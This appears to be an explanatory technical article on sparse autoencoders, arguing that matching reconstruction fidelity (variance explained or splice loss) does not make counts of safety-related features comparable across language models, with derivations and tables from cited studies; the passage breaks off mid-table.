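# Matching reconstruction fidelity when comparing sparse autoencoders across language models

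## What is being compared when features are counted in two models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. This activity consists of long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. An SAE breaks it into parts that a person can label, such as one that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to bugs in computer code, and another to flattery. Researchers have trained SAEs on many language models, and each SAE yields an inventory of such parts, sometimes with millions of entries.

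The number of features concerning deception, weapons or manipulation in a model's inventory depends on the SAE as well as on the model, and a larger SAE will usually yield more of them from the same model. If one model's inventory holds 900 such features and another's holds 400, the difference could therefore come from the SAEs rather than from the first model having more machinery for doing harm. One proposed remedy is to compare only SAEs that reproduce their models' activity equally well. Judging that remedy requires some idea of what an SAE does to a single piece of activity and how features are counted.

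### Activations, features and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes this vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds something to it. The value of the residual stream at one token and one layer is an activation, written $x$. It is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to thousands in large ones. The model that supplies the activations is called the SAE's subject model.

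An SAE can be attached at points other than the residual stream. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at three points in each layer of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and reconstruction quality varied with both the point and the layer. Two feature counts should therefore at least come from corresponding points and layers, and deciding which layers correspond takes judgement when the models have different numbers of them.

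The usual reason for not simply reading the $d$ numbers rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, took as its starting point. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The second is that it fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both are right, any single coordinate mixes many concepts, so one has to look for the directions instead.

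Here, a feature is a property of the subject model. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with a direction that is meant to capture a feature. Many papers use "feature" for both, which does little harm except in feature counts, because people are actually counting latents.

### One activation through an SAE

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation into a score for every latent, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from the latents that remain switched on. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, the equations are

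$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here $b$ is a learned offset. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ produces $n$ scores, one per latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction error is $x - \hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared length of the error small on average.

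A toy case in three dimensions shows the steps. Let the offset be zero, let $k = 2$, and let there be four latents with these directions:

- latent 1: (1, 0, 0)
- latent 2: (0, 1, 0)
- latent 3: (0, 0, 1), which responds to legal documents
- latent 4: (0.6, 0.8, 0), which responds to threats

Suppose the encoder reads along the same directions. For the activation $x = (1, 2, 4)$, the four scores are 1, 2, 4 and 2.2, so the SAE keeps latents 3 and 4. The decoder computes 4 × (0, 0, 1) + 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.32, 1.76, 4). The error is (−0.32, 0.24, 0), with squared length 0.16. The SAE has represented this token as mostly legal document and partly threat, and the reconstruction is nearly correct.

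Changing the SAE can also change the reconstruction, even when the activation stays the same. With $k = 1$, only latent 3 is active and the squared error rises to 5. With $k = 2$ but latent 4 deleted, latents 2 and 3 are active and the squared error is 1. If the SAE instead gains a fifth latent that responds to blackmail, with direction (0.447, 0.894, 0), that latent scores 2.24, just enough to displace latent 4, and the error falls to zero. A person counting latents related to harm would find one in the four-latent dictionary and two in the five-latent dictionary, even though the subject model is the same.

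In some other designs, the number of active latents varies from token to token, and researchers report the average. Templeton and colleagues let any latent with a positive score stay active, and added a penalty to the training objective that grows with the total activity. JumpReLU SAEs, another common design, give each latent its own threshold.

### Width, sparsity and fidelity

Two numbers describe the shape of an SAE. The dictionary width, $n$, is the total number of latents. The sparsity, written $L_0$ or $k$, is the average number active on one token (a confusing name, since a high value means a less sparse SAE). Fidelity, meaning how closely the reconstructions match the activations, depends on both. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to SAEs that they had trained on GPT-4:

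$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k \ln n} \;+\; e^{\,-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

$L$ is the mean squared error, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second does not contain $n$, so on this fit some error remains however wide the dictionary gets. (Researchers call the part of the activations that current SAEs fail to explain "dark matter".)

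For a width of 131,072 and 128 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.34. With 32 active latents, the same width gives 0.42, and the dictionary has to grow to roughly 2.4 million latents to bring the error back to 0.34. Two SAEs of one model can therefore have the same fidelity even though one has around eighteen times as many latents as the other. This is a reason to doubt that equal fidelity alone makes feature counts comparable.

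The same thing happens in publicly released SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports figures for SAEs on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. A dictionary of about 16,000 latents with 82 active leaves 20.6% of the variance unexplained, and one of about 64,000 latents with 38 active leaves 21.3%. These shares differ by less than a percentage point, but the second dictionary has four times as many latents to label. With about 16,000 latents, cutting the number active from 82 to 42 raises the unexplained share to 24.5%. Width also affects a test based on the model's predictions. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which studies the same layer, the damage from substituting reconstructions for activations falls from 0.521 to 0.353 to 0.276 as the width rises from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000, with 20 latents active throughout.

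An SAE is therefore one of many possible combinations of width, sparsity and fidelity, and nobody has a principled way to choose among them. Fidelity alone is not enough to decide. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly, by giving every possible activation its own latent, but would be useless. They also say that comparing errors across widths is "not a fair comparison", because reconstruction is easier with a wider dictionary. Developers respond by releasing SAEs with a range of settings. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, comes in several widths and in three bands of sparsity, from 10–20 active latents up to 60–150.

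Even when the point is fixed, the list of features can change from one training run to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting values. Only 30% of the latents in one SAE had a close counterpart in the other. The counts could still agree, since two different lists can have the same number of entries on a topic, but it is doubtful that "the features of Llama 3 8B" refers to a single list.

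### How a safety-feature count is made

A safety-feature count is the number of an SAE's latents that are labelled as relevant to safety. With a hundred thousand latents or more, the labelling has to be automatic. Typically, one language model writes a short description of each latent from the text snippets that activate it most strongly, and a second model uses that description to classify the latent as relevant to safety or not.

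*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a count of features labelled safety-related in a public 131,072-latent SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, though the purpose was to find good training data, not to compare models. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judged whether each of 129,130 feature descriptions was safety-related. It marked 11,470, or about 9%.

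They also tried a rule that ignores descriptions and selects a latent if it is active on a larger share of safety-related prompts than of ordinary ones. With a set of harmful prompts, this rule selected 54,390 latents, nearly five times as many. With a set of prompts that only look harmful, it selected 30,861. Of the 8,718 latents that the language model marked and that are ever active on the harmful prompts, the rule selected 7,509, but it also selected about 47,000 others, and one of its fifty top-scoring latents responds to pedicures and related beauty treatments.

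Some methods do not produce a useful count. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, rank latents by how differently they respond to safe and unsafe answers and keep a preset number from the top. That suits their purpose, but it means the researcher chooses the count in advance. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched by hand, using prompts on a topic of interest, which produces examples but no total. Before matching fidelity, a comparison between models therefore needs to apply the same labelling rule to both, using descriptions of similar quality. Interpreting a latent for deception also requires caution. Templeton and colleagues warn that a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying.

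Even with a fixed labelling rule, the raw count changes with dictionary width. The best-known reason is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they describe a single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE that becomes two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A count of San Francisco features would therefore rise from one to eleven with no change in the model. Wider dictionaries also add latents that capture information the smaller ones miss. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some duplicated existing latents, while others improved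 the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had been missing something. A higher count may therefore reflect splitting or real discoveries about the model, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

### The proposal and what it assumes

Under the matching proposal, researchers train or select an SAE for each model so that the two SAEs have equal fidelity, and only then compare the safety-feature counts. Fidelity could be measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the share of the variation in a model's activations that the reconstructions miss, or by how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstructions replace its real activations.

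If model B shows fewer deception latents than model A, the reason may be that B's SAE was worse and missed more. Matching the two SAEs' reconstruction fidelity is meant to rule this out, but it can do so only if equal scores mean equal coverage. Each SAE must have captured the same proportion of what its model computes, and in particular the same proportion of what bears on safety.

That is a strong assumption, because fidelity is an average over many tokens, while a count is a tally of specific concepts. Even within a single model, fidelity can be a poor guide to which concepts an SAE captures. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough on request, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. Whether a concept got its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimate that capturing a concept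 that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with around a billion working latents. Such a rare concept hardly affects average fidelity, so an SAE may omit it with almost no loss.

An SAE's reconstruction can preserve a concept even if no single latent represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. An SAE with these two latents could score well on fidelity and add nothing to a count of New York City latents. A count of safety-relevant latents could miss fraud in the same way if the SAE represents it through a combination of latents.

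Li and colleagues supply the most direct evidence, though they were not testing the proposal. They trained their public SAE further on an equal mix of safety-related and general text. The old and new versions have the same width and perform nearly the same on general text, where they explain 75.6% and 76.0% of the variance with 50 and 54 latents active. On safety-related text, the old version explains 73.0% and the new one 84.3%. The activation rule described above selects 54,390 latents on the harmful prompts with the old version and 58,729 with the new one, an increase of 8%. On prompts that only look harmful, the increase is 11%. Both SAEs belong to the same model, so a difference between models cannot explain these increases, yet the pair would have passed a matching test run on general text.

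A defender of matching could argue, and it seems right, that the test should have used safety-related text, on which the pair would have failed, as it should. But Li and colleagues could measure the gap only because they had assembled 51 public collections of harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and similar material. The test can't be run this way for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet collected examples of.

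## What does it mean for two autoencoders to explain the same share of variance?

The usual measure of an SAE's fidelity sets its errors against those of a crude alternative, which is to predict the model's average activation for every token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a report on Google DeepMind's SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, define the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) this way:

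$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over tokens. The numerator is the SAE's mean squared error, and the denominator is the variance of the activations, which equals the error from always predicting $\bar{x}$. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting $\bar{x}$. A bad enough SAE can score above 1. Many papers, including *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), report the variance explained, which is 1 minus FVU.

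The denominator depends only on the subject model, the layer and the text, not on the SAE. The small SAE in the earlier example had a squared error of 0.16. If that were its average error and the model's activations had a variance of 16, its FVU would be 0.01. With a variance of 1.6, the same error would give an FVU of 0.10.

Reconstruction error has to be divided by the variance, or by something similar, because raw errors are even harder to compare across models. Current transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward block, so the raw size of the numbers in the residual stream means little by itself.

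Delisle and Tan trained SAEs of one design on several models, including GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. The mean squared error is about 570 for the GPT-2 SAE and about 1,540 for the Qwen SAE. But the Qwen SAE has the lower FVU, 0.0004 against 0.0044, because FVU divides the error by the variance of the activations, and Qwen's activations have about 32 times the variance of GPT-2's.

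### One direction and the rest

Almost all of the variance in Qwen's activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). PC1 is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and $w_1$ is its share of the total variance. Delisle and Tan split the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) into a part for PC1 and a part for all other directions, which they call content.

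The derivation needs only Pythagoras's theorem. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error, $e_\parallel$ its component along PC1, and $e_\perp$ what remains. These two are at right angles, so $\|e\|^2 = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2$. The variance splits in the same way. If $V$ is the total, then $w_1 V$ lies along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ lies outside it. Averaging the squared errors over tokens and dividing by $V$ gives

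$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_\parallel\|^2}{w_1 V} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2}{(1-w_1)V}.$$

The first fraction is the FVU along PC1 alone, and the second is the FVU outside it, so

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

This much is exact. In practice SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, and Delisle and Tan found that errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term leaves

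$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1},$$

which held to within 0.2% in all nine models where they checked it. If PC1 holds 90% of the variance, the share of content that the SAE misses is ten times the reported FVU. If PC1 holds 99%, it is a hundred times.

### Why PC1 can hold nearly all the variance

A few enormous coordinates cause this. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the largest coordinate in one layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced around 40,000 coordinates at that layer, of which at most four were enormous. These always appeared in the same two positions of the vector, and only on the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break.

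These massive activations barely depend on what the text is about. Across 100 passages, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had an average magnitude of 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values to zero, the model could no longer predict text. When they set them to their averages instead, its performance hardly changed, so the model uses them as constants.

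Such constants can serve as a default target for attention. Attention heads put much of their weight on the tokens that carry massive activations. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) interpret this as a way for a head to contribute almost nothing when its output would not be useful.

A few such tokens can dominate the variance, because variance grows with the square of distance. Suppose that 1% of tokens lie 100 units away from the rest, all in the same direction, and that the remaining variance totals 1. The gap between the two groups contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 to the variance. PC1 then points along the gap and accounts for 99% of the total.

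Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a general version for activations without the mean subtracted. If the first token's squared length is $M$ and the squared lengths of all the others add up to $R$, then the leading direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total, and more if the other tokens partly point the same way. To test the cause directly, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's length then stayed within about twice that of the others, and the activations no longer collapsed towards one direction.

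The effect varies by layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks write the massive values and a few late blocks cancel them by writing their negatives. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fourth and fifth of 28 layers write the values, the last two cancel them, and the layers between carry them along. In Pythia-160M, an open research model, Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share at 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. In randomly initialised copies of the model, the share never went much above 5%. PC1 therefore tends to dominate in the middle of a model, where researchers often attach SAEs.

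The size of the effect also differs between models for reasons that have little to do with their capabilities. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changes to a model's design could suppress massive activations without making it worse at predicting text, so two equally capable models could have very different values of $w_1$.

### Nine models compared

For their main comparison, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layer of each model. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation vectors had dimensions, or between 2,048 and 16,384 depending on the model. They trained on five million tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into passages of at most 128 tokens. The figures below were measured on 200,000 tokens of held-out text and averaged over three to five training runs.

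| Subject model | PC1's share of variance ($w_1$) | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
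| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

Total FVU varies by a factor of 180 across these models, and content FVU by a factor of three. Total FVU rises down the table as $w_1$ falls, with one exception among the Pythia models. The usual score mostly measures how dominant PC1 is and depends less on the quality of the SAE.

Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. Only 0.112% of the layer's variance lies outside PC1, so an SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and captured nothing else would still explain 99.89%. Qwen's actual SAE explains 99.96%. Almost all of the 0.037% it misses lies outside PC1, so it misses about a third of the variance there (0.037/0.112 ≈ 0.33).

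In Gemma-2-9B, 30.7% of the variance lies outside PC1. The SAE leaves 6.7% of the total variance unexplained, so its content FVU is 0.067 / 0.307, or 0.217. Its usual FVU, measured over the total variance, is 180 times as high as the Qwen SAE's, but its content FVU is about a third lower.

Matching SAEs on variance explained can therefore leave them missing very different shares of the content. If both must explain 99.9% of the variance and both rebuild PC1 exactly, a Qwen SAE could miss 89% of the content, whereas a Gemma-2-9B SAE could miss only 0.3%. The problem also arises with less extreme pairs. The SAEs for Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B explain 99.0% and 98.7% of the variance, which many people would accept as a match, but the Pythia-160M SAE misses 15% of the content and the Pythia-6.9B SAE misses 28%.

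### How the choice of tokens moves the score

Since massive activations sit on a few tokens, a researcher can change $w_1$ by leaving those tokens out. Lieberum and colleagues did this when they trained and evaluated Gemma Scope, by dropping the special markers that open and close a text. Delisle and Tan recalculated PC1 for several models after dropping the first token of each passage, and then after dropping special markers as well:

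| Subject model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping one token per passage makes total and content FVU nearly equal for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It has almost no effect for Qwen-2.5-7B, where content FVU would still be about 300 times total FVU. This is probably because Qwen also has massive activations on later tokens, as LLaMA2-7B does on full stops and line breaks. Applying the same exclusion rule to Llama and Qwen therefore doesn't make their scores comparable.

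Dropping the first token is unreliable even for a single model. Llama-3.1-8B normally receives a marker at the start of its text, but when Delisle and Tan ran it without the marker, dropping the first token lowered the first principal component's share of the variance only from 98% to 91%.

Passage length also matters, because longer passages have proportionally fewer opening tokens. Delisle and Tan evaluated a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on 128-token passages and on text packed into 2,049-token sequences. With the longer sequences, the usual score, total FVU, worsened about fivefold, from 0.024 to 0.119, while content FVU improved slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178.

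*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of SAE errors, uses only tokens after position 200 in each passage, on the grounds that SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily. This is a sensible precaution within a study, but the resulting score is not comparable with one that includes the opening tokens.

### Rescaling and filtering

Some researchers rescale the activations before training. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations at a given point in the model by one fixed number. This doesn't change FVU, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. Gao and colleagues rescaled each token's activation vector separately, subtracting the average of its coordinates and then scaling it to length 1. They computed errors on the rescaled vectors, so a token with massive activations counts no more than any other.

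Delisle and Tan scored one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries in both the original and the rescaled units. Its content FVU was 10.9 times its total FVU in the original units, but only 1.03 times in the rescaled units. One argument for rescaling is that the model itself rescales each token before the next block processes it. But the two versions measure different things, so a published figure for variance explained is hard to interpret unless the units are stated.

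A third approach is to filter out activations of extreme length. Alibaba's Qwen team did this when training the SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The team says these activations were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, often on the first token, but gives no cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on SAEs for Qwen3-8B.

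At an early layer, one SAE with 50 active latents had a total FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, slightly worse than always predicting the average. Removing 0.8% of the tokens lowered this to 0.24. At a middle layer, the same filter raised the FVU from 0.225 to 0.329, even though it removed exactly the tokens that the SAE reconstructed worst. Those tokens had inflated the FVU's denominator, which made large errors look small. At a late layer, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed no tokens and gave an FVU of 0.074, while a cutoff of 10 times the median gave 0.283.

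### Released dictionaries

Most people who compare feature counts will use public SAEs, so it matters how these behave under their own conventions. Delisle and Tan found a median ratio of content FVU to total FVU between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries and Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B. Variance explained is usually a fair guide to content for these SAEs. The ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For the Qwen-Scope SAEs, it was 99 on all tokens and about 1.03 at the early and middle layers with the filter on.

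The gap is larger than the medians in some layers. For example, two Gemma Scope SAEs would look well matched on total FVU for a comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. One has about 64,000 latents with 74 active and leaves 17.7% of the smaller model's variance unexplained. The other has about 128,000 latents with 58 active and leaves 17.5% of the larger model's variance unexplained. But their content FVUs are 0.220 and 0.272. Matching on content FVU would instead pair the first SAE with the larger model's SAE that has 110 active latents, whose content FVU is 0.227 and whose total FVU is 0.146.

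SAEs at different layers of the same model can also fail to reconstruct the same share of the content but differ in total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). In Gemma-3-1B, two Gemma Scope 2 SAEs of equal width, with about 60 active latents, each miss 27% of the content. Their total FVU is 0.124 at layer 13 and 0.200 at layer 22.

Different conventions can also make a small SAE seem to beat a much larger one. Delisle and Tan's own SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 latents and leaves 4.7% of the variance unexplained. The 16,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionary mentioned earlier, with 82 latents active at a neighbouring layer, leaves 20.6% unexplained. The first figure includes the opening marker and the second excludes it. On content, the two are much closer, at 20.8% and 25.7%, and differences in layer and training text could account for the remaining gap.

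### What the remedies fix

Reporting content FVU is the simplest remedy, since it works on existing SAEs and needs only an estimate of PC1. But it leaves out PC1 itself, which the models use. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component of every activation with its overall average, Qwen-2.5-7B's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 2.58 to 8.44. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 2.60 to 4.61, and Gemma-2-9B's from 2.76 to 3.09. An SAE that reconstructed the content well and PC1 badly would have a very low content FVU but could still make the model much worse at predicting text.

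The models appear to use PC1 mostly for internal processing rather than to represent what the text means. Replacing PC1 with its average at each position in the passage, instead of one average for all tokens, brought Llama's loss back to 2.60. Delisle and Tan also trained simple classifiers to read sentiment, news topic and emotion from the activations, and removing PC1 changed their average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. This supports leaving PC1 out when the aim is to count concepts, although none of the tasks concerned deception or harmful intent. Qwen is again an exception, since its loss was still 4.44 with the average for each position. Its PC1 must therefore carry something that position does not determine.

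A more thorough remedy, which Delisle and Tan call "bypass", is to remove PC1 before training. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's reconstruction. The model still receives PC1, but no latent has to represent it.

Bypass stores each token's PC1 component separately, which frees SAE latents to represent other content. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents in a standard SAE were at least slightly aligned with PC1. In Qwen, even ordinary tokens had 27 such latents active, compared with about three in GPT-2. Accordingly, bypass lowered content FVU by 34% in Qwen, from 0.330 to 0.218, but by only 1% to 5% in the other models. Little of the gain in Qwen came from storing an extra number per token, because an SAE with 63 active latents plus PC1 kept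 99% of the gain.

Bypass has two drawbacks for counting features. First, the information in PC1 passes through without any latent that a person could label, which matters most in Qwen, where PC1 seems to carry the most information. Second, bypass hardly makes the dictionary as a whole more stable. Across entire dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred in a second training run, although among the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions, the share that recurred rose from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen.

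Filtering can also be applied during training, where it is the least convincing of the remedies. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B without activations whose norms exceeded ten times the median. Its content FVU on all tokens was 253, because it had never learned to handle the extreme ones. On the remaining tokens it was also worse than a standard SAE, at 0.343 against 0.278. The scores on those tokens imply that PC1 still held about 95% of the variance, so the filter had not removed the underlying problem. In Qwen3-8B, a similar filter reduced PC1's share to about 3% at the early and middle layers, so a filter that works for one model can fail for a closely related one.

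All of these approaches still weight directions by variance. After PC1 is removed, the next 64 principal components of GPT-2 account for 46% of the content variance, and the other 703 directions share the rest. An SAE's score rises more from a slight improvement along a high-variance direction than from capturing a low-variance one completely, regardless of which matters more to the model's behaviour.

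Whitening addresses this weighting by rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without this step, and converted the reconstructions back to the original units for scoring. For TopK SAEs, variance explained fell from 0.837 to 0.794 with whitening, but average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.9% on 35 tests of whether a single latent can detect a given property of the text. The SAEs with lower fidelity were therefore better at finding labelled concepts, which is more relevant to counting features.

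Delisle and Tan found that training with whitening on Qwen-2.5-7B cut content FVU by 39% but made total FVU 2.4 times as large. The reduction in content FVU was slightly larger than with bypass at the same number of stored values. On Gemma-2-2B, whitening made content FVU slightly worse.

Giving every direction equal weight also has a drawback. Sarawatula and Klindt point out that some directions may be noise, in which case a whitened SAE uses part of its limited capacity to reconstruct noise. Equal weighting also discards the information, however poor, that variance gives about which directions matter. Lieberum and colleagues note that FVU doesn't measure how reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions, and they use the resulting increase in the model's loss as their primary measure instead.

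## What does it mean for two autoencoders to cost their models the same loss?

At each position in a text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, 1% gives 4.6, and 100% gives 0. The model's loss on a text is the average of these losses over all positions.

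Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured a loss of 2.54 nats for Google's Gemma-7B in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. At that loss, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 8%, since $e^{-2.54} \approx 0.079$. Every extra 0.1 nats lowers that probability by about a tenth of its value.

### The splice test

To find out how much an SAE's errors matter to the model, researchers make the model work from the reconstructions and see how far its loss rises. The steps are:

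1. Run the intact model on a held-out text, and record its loss and its predicted probabilities.
2. Run it again on the same text, but pause at the layer where the SAE attaches.
3. Replace the activation $x$ at every token with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If the SAE works on rescaled activations, convert $\hat{x}$ back to the original units first, as in *ScopeSAE* (2026).
4. Let the remaining layers finish the run as usual, and record the new loss and probabilities.

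The splice cost is the rise in loss between the two runs. A perfect SAE would have a splice cost of zero, but the model's loss would still be 2.54 rather than zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. Delisle and Tan measured the splice cost for nine models, and the next section compares their results with FVU.

Splice cost weights errors differently from FVU. Even a large error doesn't raise the loss if it lies in a direction that the later layers don't use, while a small error in a direction they depend on can raise it a lot. Errors also spread between tokens, because attention in the later layers carries information from one token to another.

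### Five ways to report the damage

Write $H$ for the intact model's loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ for its loss with the reconstructions in place, and $H_{\text{zero}}$ for its loss when a vector of zeros replaces every activation. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the intact and the spliced model give to the next token, and let $C(h)$ be the computing power needed to train a model of the same family to a loss of $h$. Researchers can then put a number on the damage in at least five ways:

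| Measure | Formula | What a fair comparison between models requires |
|---|---|---|
| Splice cost | $H_{\text{SAE}} - H$ | A nat is worth the same in both models |
| Relative increase | $(H_{\text{SAE}} - H)/H$ | A nat's worth is inversely proportional to the model's loss |
| Loss recovered | $1 - \dfrac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H}{H_{\text{zero}} - H}$ | Zeroing the activations is an equivalent injury in both models |
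| KL divergence | $\mathbb{E}\sum_t P(t)\ln\dfrac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$ | Equal shifts in the predictions matter equally in both models |
| Compute recovered | $C(H_{\text{SAE}})/C(H)$ | Both developers spent their compute about equally efficiently |

Loss recovered is a common choice. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026), for example, uses it to compare a compressed SAE design with the ordinary one. This does little harm, because with the model, layer and text fixed, $H$ and $H_{\text{zero}}$ are constants, so loss recovered ranks SAEs in the same order as splice cost.

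Even then, percentages calculated from loss recovered depend on the baseline. Mendoza-Smith reports that one compressed SAE for Qwen2.5-3B has a loss-recovered score 84% as high as the ordinary SAE's. That percentage would have been lower if the baseline had been less destructive than zeroing, even if splicing in each SAE had raised the loss by the same amount.

### How 98.2% and 10% can describe the same SAE

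Gao and colleagues introduced the compute measure because they distrusted loss recovered. Their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and reconstructed GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, scored 98.2% on loss recovered. But with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Both figures describe one splice cost. The first compares it with the damage from zeroing the residual stream, and that damage is enormous. The results that Rajamanoharan and colleagues obtained for Gemma-7B show the scale. These three SAEs have 196,608 latents each and similar sparsity:

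| Layer | Active latents | Spliced loss | Zeroed loss | Splice cost | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.4 | 2.83 | 16.2 | 0.285 | 97.9% |
| 13 | 29.5 | 2.90 | 30.4 | 0.358 | 98.7% |
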